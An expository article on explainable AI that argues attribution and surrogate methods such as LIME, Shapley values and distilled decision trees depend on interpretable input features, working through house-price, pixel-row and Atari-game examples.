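# Why explanation methods need interpretable input features, and why pixels do not supply them

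## What a feature is and what an explanation says about it

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to tell people why a trained model gave a particular output. Many of its methods report how much each of the model's inputs mattered, which helps only people who know what those inputs are. Most people understand an input like floor area in a model that estimates house prices. But a model that names the object in a photograph takes in the colour values of single pixels, and hardly anyone could say what one pixel means.

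### From pixels to a score

A feature is a quantity that a model computes with, or that someone uses to state an explanation. An image classifier computes with colour values. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three integers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, which comes to 150,528 numbers.

The classifier turns those numbers into one score for each class. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, gives an example with three classes whose raw scores are 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Raising the number e to the power of each score gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each of these by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, rounded to two places. An explanation has to account for the "prediction score", which can mean either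 the raw score or the probability.

A neural network turns pixels into scores through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers of the layer before. These intermediate numbers are called activations. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the first layer has 96 small filters. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that these filters became detectors for edges at particular angles, fine repeating patterns and blobs of colour. Deeper layers combine these into textures, parts of objects and whole object categories. The network learned the edge detectors by being trained to label images correctly, without anyone programming them. Some researchers therefore explain networks through concepts, which are patterns such as stripes or wheels that they look for among the activations.

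The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in one prediction. If every pixel has an attribution, software can display the numbers as colours over the photograph to make a heatmap. A heatmap is a local explanation because it covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a class or a whole dataset. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin observed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that the two can differ, because a feature that matters across the dataset may have no effect on a particular prediction.

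Their paper introduced LIME, a method that hides random parts of an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a surrogate model to the changes. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one so that people can read the simple one instead. LIME's surrogate is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. This choice reflects a common belief that people can read linear models.

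### Three linear models

Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* introduces linear models with the price of a house:

price = w₁ × area + w₂ × age + b

Area is in square metres and age in years, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose that fitting this formula to past sales gave

price = 3,000 × area − 1,000 × age + 50,000

Each weight can be stated in a sentence. An extra square metre adds 3,000 to the predicted price of a house of a given age, and an extra year takes 1,000 off the predicted price of a house of a given size. The predicted price of a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres is 330,000, which is 300,000 for the area, minus 20,000 for the age, plus the bias of 50,000. The amounts for area and age are attributions, and a buyer could dispute them.

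Now scramble the columns. Replace area and age by u = area + age and v = area − age, and fit the same sales again. The model becomes

price = 1,000 × u + 2,000 × v + 50,000

The same house has u = 120 and v = 80, and the model still predicts 330,000. Its predictions for all other houses are also unchanged. But raising u by one while v stays fixed means adding half a square metre and half a year, so the weight of 1,000 on u is the combined effect of those two changes on the predicted price. That is correct but of no use to a buyer. Both weights are also positive now, so they no longer show that age lowers the price.

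The two versions would also agree with other numbers. Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, gives the weights w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the table of features (with a column of 1s for the bias) and y is the list of prices. Replacing X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, changes the weights to A⁻¹w. The new predictions are XA·A⁻¹w = Xw, the same as the old ones, so the readable and scrambled versions are equally accurate by any measure.

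People do mix columns together in practice, often for decent reasons. Principal component analysis, a routine way of compressing a table, replaces the columns with weighted sums of them. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) counts these sums as unreadable unless a note explains which columns went into them, and puts them in the same group as a column named "x12".

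A linear model of an image has the same form once more. Li and colleagues shrink the picture to four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and compute a score for "cat":

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

Every weight is visible. The second pixel lowers the cat score by 115.5 and, because its weight for "dog" is 1.3, raises the dog score by 300.3. As in the house model, we can say that one more unit of brightness in the second pixel lowers the cat score by 0.5. But we can't say what the second pixel represents, because it is a position in a grid that falls on an ear in one photograph and on a sofa in the next. The floor-area column, by contrast, holds floor area in every row. Li and colleagues note that moving the camera changes all the pixels, even though the cat is the same. They also show three altered copies of a photograph, one partly covered, one shifted by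 a single pixel and one tinted, that are all equally far from the original when measured pixel by pixel.

A feature is interpretable if the intended reader can state its meaning and that meaning stays the same from one input to the next. Floor area meets both conditions. The scrambled column u keeps the same meaning, but nobody can express it in useful words. A pixel has a meaning in a limited sense, the amount of red at one spot, but what the spot shows changes from one photograph to the next.

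Pixel weights can be meaningful when we look at them all together. A linear classifier has one weight per pixel and colour for each class, so we can draw the weights for "horse" as a picture, which looks like a blurry horse. In a copy of Stanford's course notes, *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), the horse appears to have two heads, because the training photographs include horses facing left and horses facing right. We learn something real about the model from this picture, but only by looking at shapes that hundreds of pixels form, and we couldn't learn it from any single weight. This method also needs a model with one fixed set of weights per class. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so there is no such picture to draw.

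Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that understanding a model part by part requires inputs that are "individually interpretable", which rules out some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features". Lipton was also wary of models that meet this requirement. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Having many features can also make a model hard to interpret. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, counts linear models as interpretable, except those with hundreds of features and complex interactions.

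Readable columns can mislead even when there are only two. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although x₂ contains nothing of s and only cancels the disturbance. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Blood pressure also varies with age for reasons unrelated to the disease, so a good model gives age a weight to correct for this.

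*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such cases refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. It seems safer to conclude only that the weight on age correctly describes what the model computes, and that readers go wrong when they take it as evidence that older people get the disease more or less often. Interpretable features are necessary for reading a model, but they do not prevent this mistake.

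### Translating the model's features into the reader's

An explanation need not use the same features as the model. Zytek and colleagues distinguish a model-ready feature space, which developers design for accuracy, from an interpretable one, which suits the people who act on the output. They had worked with social workers who used a linear model with more than 400 features to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. Although people had made all the features by hand and given them English names, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

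Some of the trouble was wording. The model needed yes-or-no columns, so screeners had to interpret lines like "role of child is sibling is FALSE" when they would have preferred a plain negative such as "the child has no siblings". Rewording fixes that problem, but it would not have helped the screener who saw that missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the risk score, and who understood the feature but could not imagine why it would be protective. The best form for a feature also depends on the user. Security analysts on another of the team's projects found the raw network logs more useful than the summary features computed from them.

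Sokol and Flach (2024) study this kind of translation in general in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*. They describe an interpretable representation as an interface between the data a computer processes and the information a person can understand. The most common version is a list with a 1 for each part of the input that is present and a 0 for each part that is absent.

Text is the easy case. A classifier that scores how favourable a review is may compute with word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words and mean nothing to a reader. The interpretable representation instead has one entry per word, 1 if the word is kept and 0 if it is deleted, so the review "the film was not good" becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Setting the fourth entry to 0 deletes "not". The classifier then receives "the film was good", converts it to embeddings and returns a new score, presumably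 a much higher one. LIME repeats this with many random deletions and fits its linear surrogate to the 1s and 0s, so that each weight belongs to a word. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model of 1,000 decision trees that took averaged embeddings as input, a model they thought impossible to interpret without a technique like LIME.

Words suit this treatment because readers already know them, they mean roughly the same thing from one review to the next, and a text classifier can still process a sentence with a word missing. Using words also involves choices. One entry per word loses word order, and Sokol and Flach recommend adding entries for groups of words, which would let "not good" count as a unit. They complain that most users of these methods accept whatever representation came with the software, though that representation determines which question the explanation answers.

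Images have no words, so LIME uses superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that an algorithm groups because they look alike. LIME cannot simply delete a patch, because the classifier requires all 150,528 input numbers, so it must replace the patch's pixels with other values. Superpixels also cannot explain some models. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No list of present and absent patches can convey what that model does, since the tone is in every patch.

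### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation in readable terms can still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and "plausibility" for how convincing people find the explanation.

An explanation can describe a classifier well without describing the subject it classifies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on newsgroup posts to tell atheism from Christianity, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. When LIME explained one of its predictions, the words with weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. These words have nothing to do with how atheists differ from Christians, but the explanation was a good account of the classifier, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99%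 of those were in the atheism class. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after the team had removed many of the words that do not generalise, did worse on the newsgroups (88.6%) and better on the web pages (69.0%).

If the explanation had listed "God" and "church" instead, it would have been plausible but false, and readers would have had no reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but false explanation may be the worst kind when legal consequences depend on it. Language models that explain their own answers may be especially prone to giving such explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training them on human approval makes their explanations of themselves less faithful.

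Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests that researchers use rest on different assumptions and can give different verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open problem. Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by explaining a model whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This was a favourable case, because the classifiers computed with the presence and absence of words, which were also the features of the explanation. Explaining an image network requires translating 150,528 colour values into patches or concepts,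 usually with no list of right answers to check the explanation against.

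## What each kind of explanation method requires of its features

Some explanation methods report a weight for each feature, some sort inputs by comparing features with thresholds, and some change a feature and record what happens to the prediction. The requirements a method places on its features depend on how it uses them, and four requirements cover most cases.

- A feature means something alone, so that a sentence about it is worth reading without the others.
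- It means the same in every input.
- Someone can change it without producing an input that could never occur.
- It belongs to a set small enough for a person to read.

Floor area meets all four requirements well, but even ordinary tabular data can violate the third. For example, raising the number of rooms to twelve while keeping the floor area at 40 square metres produces an unrealistic house.

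Pixels do worse because they mean little alone, their meaning changes between photographs, and there are too many of them to read. Whether we can change pixels safely depends partly on how many we change. A photograph with one odd pixel is unusual but possible, since camera sensors have faults, but a camera doesn't produce a photograph with half its pixels replaced by grey.

### What the methods need

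| Method | Means something alone | Same meaning in every input | Can change without an impossible input | Small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | needed | needed | not needed | needed |
| Decision trees and rules | needed | needed | not needed | needed, at least along one path |
| Permutation importance and partial dependence | needed | needed | needed | helpful |
| Counterfactuals | needed | not needed | needed | needed for the changed features |
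| Attributions for one prediction | needed | not needed | needed if the method removes features | needed |

A linear model applies the same weight to a feature in every input, so the weight is useful to know only if the feature means the same thing in every input. Reading the weights doesn't require altering the inputs, so the weights accurately describe the model's formula even if one feature could not change while the others stay fixed.

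In a decision tree, each internal node compares a feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right, and each end point, or leaf, holds a prediction. The comparisons on the way to a leaf form an if-then rule. How small a tree has to be depends on what the reader wants from it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use Lipton's distinction between reproducing one decision by hand and reading the whole model. A single decision in a deep tree can be easy to reproduce even when the whole tree is too large to read, because the decision uses only one path. They measure how easy a decision is to reproduce by running time, and how easy the model is to read by its size in bytes. They first rewrite every model as plain step-by-step code so that software shortcuts do not hide the differences.

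Permutation importance shuffles the values in one column of a table and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. Both methods combine one row's value with the rest of another row, which is how they produce the twelve-room flat. Long lists of features are less of a problem for these methods, since a reader can look at the top ten and ignore the rest.

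A counterfactual states what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. It concerns one input, so it doesn't matter what the feature means in other inputs. The same is true of an attribution for a single prediction. If a pixel falls on an eye in one photograph, it can be read as part of the eye when explaining that prediction, whatever it shows in other photographs. But LIME and Shapley values both hide features and record the effect, so they rely on the model responding sensibly to an input with parts missing. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), which explains game-playing networks, warns that crude masking can create states unlike any that occur in the game. Its Shapley formula instead averages the network's output over states that the network does visit and that match the unmasked features.

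### Pixel (112,112)

Pixels are least suited to global methods, which require a feature to keep its meaning across a dataset. The pixel in row 112 and column 112, near the centre of a 224 by 224 photograph, might fall on a dog's eye in one photo and on grass in the next.

To compute the permutation importance of a pixel near the centre, we shuffle its values among the photographs. This might put a green dot on an eye in one photograph and a dark brown dot on a lawn in another. If accuracy fell a lot, we would know that the model depends on whatever is near the centre, but we could not conclude anything about the subject of the photographs.

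Partial dependence can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose darkening the pixel raises the "dog" score by 0.02 in the first photo, because a pupil is dark, and lowers it by 0.02 in the second. The average effect is zero and the curve is flat, although the pixel mattered in both photos. A local method would report both effects.

How informative a global average over pixels is depends on how well the images are aligned. In passport photographs with the eyes all at the same height, a pixel keeps much of its meaning, so the average can be informative. The linear classifier's blurry two-headed horse was an intermediate case, and most photographs are not aligned at all.

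### Two lit pixels in a row of eight

Even a pixel with a fixed meaning can be useless on its own. For example, suppose a row of eight pixels has exactly two lit, and the pattern is called "adjacent" if the lit pixels are neighbours. The third pixel always shows whether position three is lit. Of the 28 ways to choose two pixels, 7 are adjacent, so the base rate is 1/4.

Suppose we check one pixel and find that it is lit. The other lit pixel is equally likely to be any of the remaining seven. The chance that the two are adjacent is therefore 1/7 if the pixel we checked is at an end of the row, where it has one neighbour, and 2/7 if it is inside the row, where it has two. Both are close to 1/4, the chance before we checked. Whichever pixel we check, and whether it is lit or dark, the best guess remains "not adjacent", which was already right for 21 of the 28 patterns.

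The same patterns can also be described by the gap, which is the distance between the two lit pixels. The pixels are adjacent only when the gap is 1, so the tree needs just one split and has two leaves.

A tree that splits on pixels needs at least four leaves for "adjacent", because no leaf can cover more than two of the seven adjacent patterns. The path to a leaf fixes some pixels as lit and some as dark. If it fixes one pixel as lit, at most two adjacent patterns can reach the leaf, one with the left neighbour lit and one with the right. If it fixes two as lit, only one pattern can. If it fixes none as lit, it must rule out all but two neighbouring pixels, because any three candidates include a pair that do not touch, so again only one pattern fits. One tree with four "adjacent" leaves has 18 leaves in total. Another has only 12, but seven of them are for "adjacent". In a row of 224 pixels,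 a pixel tree needs at least 112 leaves for "adjacent", while a tree that splits on the gap still needs only one split.

Linear weights on the pixels can't distinguish adjacent pairs of pixels from non-adjacent ones. Pixels 1 and 2 are adjacent, as are 3 and 4, but 1 and 3 are not, nor are 2 and 4. The two adjacent pairs contain the same four pixels as the two non-adjacent pairs, so their scores add up to the same total whatever the weights are. No threshold can therefore have both adjacent pairs above it and both non-adjacent pairs below it.

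Permutation importance fails for a different reason. Each pixel is lit in a quarter of the patterns, so when we shuffle its column, an average of 5/8 of the rows keep their original value. The other 3/8 end up with one or three lit pixels instead of two. Every row the shuffle changes is therefore an impossible pattern, and the importance score measures how the model responds to patterns it was never meant to classify.

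Pixels can still work as inputs for a model, because the eight values contain everything needed to compute the gap, and a neural network can compute it in an inner layer. Pixels become a problem when an explanation uses them one by one.

### The smallest change to a photograph

Suppose pixels 3 and 6 are lit, and someone wants to know what would have made them adjacent. Flipping any single pixel gives an impossible pattern. The smallest change that gives a possible pattern is to move one lit pixel next to the other, which can be done in four ways, leaving 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, or 6 and 7 lit. If the feature is the gap between the lit pixels, the only answer is that the gap would have had to be 1 instead of 3.

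The smallest change that flips a prediction is harder to interpret when the input is a photograph. Suppose a linear classifier has 150,528 inputs and its weights have an average size of 0.0001. Changing one colour value from 0 to 255 typically moves the score by about 0.03. But if we change every value by one unit, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the effects add up and the score rises by about 15. In the earlier three-class example, the highest and lowest raw scores were less than 7 apart. Nobody would notice a change of one unit in 255. A deep network is not linear, but it often behaves almost linearly over such small distances, and a search for the smallest change that flips its prediction usually finds a pattern like this.

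Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation. It is a literal counterfactual, since the model's output would have been different, and it is useful to anyone worried about attacks on the model. But it doesn't give a reason for the output, because it consists of some 150,000 tiny adjustments, none of which means anything alone, and the altered photograph still shows the same dog. Minimising the number of changed pixels instead of the size of the changes doesn't help much, as it tends to produce a few oddly coloured dots.

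Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, recalls an experiment in which science faculty assessed identical résumés for a lab manager post, some under the name John and others under Jennifer. They favoured John. The result is informative because a name is a single feature that everyone understands, and because a résumé with the other name is still realistic. An equally informative counterfactual for an image classifier would need to change something like the shape of an ear while keeping the photograph realistic.

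### Decision trees that play video games

Video games are a good place to look for readable features because a game has both pixels on a screen and a short list of objects with positions. Programs can be trained to play these games by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from rewards. A program's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state of the game. Several teams have replaced a neural network's policy with a decision tree, and they generally fitted the tree to object positions rather than pixels.

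Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for the Atari game Pong with a method called VIPER. Their network played from images, while their tree used the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. VIPER runs the current tree in the game and records the states it reaches and the move the network would have made in each. It then fits a new tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong move would do more harm, and repeats. The final tree had 769 nodes and won with the maximum score of 21, as the network did. A tree of 127 nodes scored 20.

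A tree of 769 nodes is tedious to read, but named features were still useful. For a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. A program for checking logical formulas then found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swung back and forth and might miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case, found the region where the tree chose a bad move, added one node at the top to correct it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. They could describe the fault and fix it by hand because the tree's features were quantities such as the ball's position.

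They also computed, for five states of the Atari game, the smallest change that would make the tree pick another action. The calculation is the same as for a photograph, but the result is described in terms of the ball and the paddle, so a player can picture a change such as the ball being slightly further to the left.

The choice among readable features also matters. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) fitted trees to object coordinates taken from the memory of Atari games. Trees that compared single coordinates with thresholds could not get close to the networks' scores, even with many nodes. When the team added the difference between each pair of coordinates as a feature, trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight games. A paddle has to meet the ball, so the tree needs the distance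 between them, like the gap in the row of eight pixels. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar case, a tree that balances a pole on a cart. A hand-made feature named Pole_Urgency lets the tree separate actions with diagonal boundaries on a plot of angle against velocity, which a threshold on either quantity alone cannot do.

The house-price model also subtracted one column from another, defining v as area minus age, and that made it unreadable. The difference between two positions is a distance, but the difference between square metres and years has no particular meaning. Whether a combined feature is interpretable therefore depends on what goes into it, and a rule against mixing columns would have excluded the most useful features in these games.

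Even when the features are objects, small trees are hard to get. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier rule-based player of Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies. Its 16 rules refer to objects but contain 46 conditions, and a decision takes between 23 and 24 checks on average. The paper's own system uses rules only to choose among skills, such as surfacing when oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard. One version has four rules and takes three checks per decision. However, neural networks carry out the skills, and the rules don't describe how.

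There is some disagreement about how much a decision tree's size affects its readability. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) points out that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if they understand its features. The controllers in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) partly support this. Each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes, far too many to read, but counting the splits by feature still shows that 18% use the distance to the nearest target and 9% the distance to the boundary. For a tree trained on pixels, the same count would give the share of splits at each grid position.

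Readable features can also expose a bad strategy. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a decision tree for Pong based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was following its opponent more than the ball, probably because the ball flickers on screen. A heatmap might have highlighted the opponent's paddle, but as Kohler and colleagues argue, a map of important inputs does not show how the model uses them.

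Finding the bad strategy does not prevent it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested players that received objects as input on altered versions of their games. These players coped better than pixel-based ones when a game's look changed, but still relied on shortcuts when its rules of motion changed. Switching to objects need not reduce performance, though. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), object-based inputs matched or surpassed pixels across a set of Atari games.

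An Atari game keeps its objects' coordinates in memory, where a program can look them up, but a photograph has no such record. Emunds and colleagues assume that the objects are available, and they acknowledge that even the best detector makes errors. For real images the detector is normally another neural network, so the tree explains the decision given the objects but not how the objects were detected. In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues also used object positions for Atari, because the games' own states are pixels. Trees did better there than the other simple models, although the simple models as a group performed worse than the networks they imitated.

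### Inputs that another network computed

When an image has too many pixels and its objects are hard to extract, one compromise is to have a network compress the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and explain the model in terms of those numbers. Text classifiers represent words with similar embeddings. Many models take another model's embeddings as input, so an explanation method may have to work with embeddings even when nobody chose them for the explanation.

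For the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues used a network that turns four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, into 16 numbers labeled F1 to F16. They then fitted a decision tree to the 16 numbers. In one example, the tree selects action 7 because F13 is 6.81 (above the threshold of 0.81), F7 is 0.00 (below 1.97), and F11 is 11.71 (below 20.08). The path is short, there are few features, and the tree scored almost exactly as well as the network, but the team admits that F13 has no stated meaning.

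A language model also put the tree's decisions into words. Its explanation of this decision was that the player chose action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs. The explanation is fluent and accurate, but it adds no information to the numbers. A different language model might have invented a meaning for F13, such as that it detects ghosts, which would have been worse.

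The same team applied the same procedure to a game about landing a spacecraft, where the features are physical quantities. One path through the tree compares the vertical speed with −0.05, the rate of rotation with 0.02 and the vertical speed again with −0.1, and ends in firing the main engine. This is easy to understand, since a falling craft should brake. The readable tree imitated its network less well, keeping 81.8% of the network's score, so a better fit does not explain why it is clearer.

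A test of understanding can easily miss this difference. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people the tree and states from Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which action the tree would choose. People can answer correctly by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what F13 is. That tests whether they can trace a decision, which is one of the two abilities Lipton separated. Neither ability amounts to knowing why the decision makes sense in the game.

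The way models are trained helps explain why such coordinates lack names. If the next step in the model is a weighted sum of the 16 numbers, we can scramble them, as with the house prices, without changing any prediction. Training rewards good predictions, so in that case it gives no reason to prefer readable coordinates over scrambled ones. Some networks contain steps that favour particular coordinates, but those coordinates still need not have a meaning that people share. A coordinate may also be hard to change safely, because raising F13 while holding the other fifteen fixed can give a combination that no screen produces.

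### Who supplies the meaning

Zytek and colleagues write that "models are only as interpretable as their features". They base this on five projects, in child welfare, online education, computer security, surgery and satellite monitoring. They also think the phrase "interpretable feature" is too vague to be much help. They reviewed 106 papers that used the phrase or an equivalent, and only 30 gave any definition or measure of it.

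The proposed remedy is to choose features that suit the reader. For a model that predicts a car's top speed, "horsepower" suits a driver and "normalized horsepower" suits a developer. Combining columns sometimes helps, as when teachers prefer a single measure of "participation" to separate counts of videos watched and homework attempted. But the surgeons found some of the summary features harder to interpret than the original signals, so an average heart rate may need to be shown with the full recording. Sometimes the reader also needs a feature's exact formula. "Test grade over time" plainly comes from test grades, but it could be a trend or a difference from the average, and a reader can't check it without knowing which.

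Zytek and colleagues limit their claims to tables and set images aside as a separate subject. Their list of desirable feature properties does not include having the same meaning in every input, perhaps because a table's columns normally guarantee it.

A reasonable opposing view is that an image heatmap doesn't need named features because the viewer supplies the names. A viewer who sees the colour concentrated on a dog's ear thinks "ear" rather than reading a separate value for each of the 50,176 pixels. Sokol and Flach observe that images and text can remain legible with many dimensions, whereas a table becomes hard to picture beyond three. On this view, the demand for a small set of features suits tables and should not be applied to images.

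Some researchers rely on this ability when they evaluate their own methods. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) presents a game-playing network that produces masks showing where its attention falls. The paper notes that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists and evaluates the masks by visual inspection. It describes its own masks as clear and accurate, and criticises a rival method for producing masks that sit beside the objects instead of on them. The criticism is reasonable, because a viewer can name the right object only if the colour is on it.

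The opposing view seems right about single images, and it explains why heatmaps are nearly always local. It works less well for a thousand images, because someone would have to label each one "ear" or "grass" before counting anything, and the features would then be the words, not the pixels. It also covers only properties that have a location. A heatmap would highlight the same patch whether the model responded to the ear's colour or its shape. In *Latent SHAP*, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) found that pixel attributions offered no meaningful insight into a classifier that rates faces as attractive, but traits like "smiling" did.

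Testing whether viewers actually supply the right names requires experiments on people. The argument also assumes that the important pixels form a recognisable patch. Whether they do depends on the numbers a method assigns to each pixel.

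## Why single pixels receive almost no usable importance

LIME assigns one importance score to each part of an image, and a part can be as small as a single pixel. Single-pixel parts would give the most detailed heatmap possible, but LIME's formulas show why nearly all the scores would be too small or too uncertain to use. Other attribution methods avoid some of these problems but have others.

### LIME on an image

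In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analysed the image version of LIME with its default software settings. This version works in five steps.

1. **Partition.** An algorithm divides the pixels into d parts, so that each pixel belongs to exactly one part. By default the parts are superpixels, and a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels yields about 60 of them.
2. **Random on/off vector.** For each of n samples (1,000 by default), the software tosses a fair coin for every part. The result is a list z of d entries, 1 for on and 0 for off.
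3. **Replacement.** The software builds an altered image in which each pixel u of part j has the value zⱼxᵤ + (1 − zⱼ)rᵤ. Here xᵤ is the pixel's original value and rᵤ is its replacement value, by default the mean colour of the part.
4. **Weights.** The model scores the altered image, and the sample receives a weight that depends on the share a of parts that are on: π = exp(−(1 − √a)² / 2ν²). The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default, which gives a weight of 1 if every part is on, 0.50 if half are on and 0.14 if a quarter are on.
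5. **Regression.** The software finds the coefficients β₀, β₁, …, β_d that minimise the weighted sum of π(y − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)² over all samples, where y is the model's score. It adds a small penalty on large coefficients.

The coefficient βⱼ is the attribution of part j, and the software usually highlights the five parts with the largest positive coefficients.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they derived a formula for those values. The formula is complicated in general, but if the bandwidth is very large, every sample has a weight close to 1 and it reduces to

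βⱼ = 2 (E[f given part j is on] − E[f])

where f is the model's score and E is the average over all the coin tosses. Part j is on half the time, so E[f] lies halfway between the average score with the part on and the average with it off. The coefficient is therefore the difference between those two averages. If a dog classifier scores 0.6 on average when the ear is on and 0.2 when it is off, the overall average is 0.4 and the ear's coefficient is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4.

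These averages are over images in which about half of everything else is missing. That detail is responsible for much of what follows.

### Sharing credit among p parts

Suppose a detector outputs 1 if all p parts of some shape are visible and 0 otherwise. If part j is on, the other p − 1 parts must also be on, which happens with probability 1/2^(p−1). If part j is off, the score is always 0. The coefficient is the difference:

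βⱼ = 1/2^(p−1)

If the shape lies inside a single part, the coefficient is 1, as we would hope. If the shape covers four parts, each gets a coefficient of 1/8, and if it covers 20, each gets 1/524,288, or about 0.000002. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit, using 1,000 samples and repeating each run five times. The measured coefficients were close to the predicted ones.

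With more than two parts, the total importance shrinks along with each part's share. Two parts get 0.5 each, but four parts get 0.5 in total, and 20 parts get 0.00004 in total. Their description of the importance as "evenly divided" among the parts is therefore accurate only for two parts. They also point out that a part counts in full even if only a sliver of the shape falls inside it.

Suppose instead that any one of the p parts is enough, as when a classifier can recognise a zebra from any patch of stripes. The score is always 1 when part j is on, and when part j is off it is 0 only if the other p − 1 parts are off too, so the average with part j off is 1 − 1/2^(p−1). The difference is again 1/2^(p−1). LIME therefore gives the parts the same importance whether the detector needs all of them or only one.

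Shapley values shrink more slowly. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score when that part is added, taken over all orders of adding the parts one at a time to a blank image. If the detector needs every part, the score changes only when the last one is added, and each part is last in 1/p of the orders. If any part suffices, the score changes only when the first one is added, and each part is first in 1/p of the orders. Each part gets 1/p in both cases, so the values always sum to 1, but they can't distinguish the two detectors either.

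A simpler method removes one part from the complete image and records how far the score falls. This does distinguish the two detectors. If a detector needs every part, removing any one drops the score from 1 to 0, so every part gets full credit. The score stays at 1 when any single part is enough for the detector, so no part gets credit.

| Detector | Number of parts | LIME, large bandwidth | Shapley value | Removing one part |
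|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs all parts | 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Needs all parts | 20 | 0.000002 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Needs any one part | 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Needs any one part | 20 | 0.000002 | 0.05 | 0 |

With pixels, p is much larger than 20. An ear in a 224 by 224 photograph might cover 2,000 pixels. No classifier needs to see every one, so the case where many parts can stand in for each other is more realistic. *Sampling Matters in Explanations* (2025) notes that people can still make reasonable guesses about an image when most of its pixels are missing. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that, for the same reason, removing one pixel while its neighbours remain hides very little. Removing pixels one at a time would then give a heatmap of values close to zero, even for a classifier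 that depends entirely on the ear.

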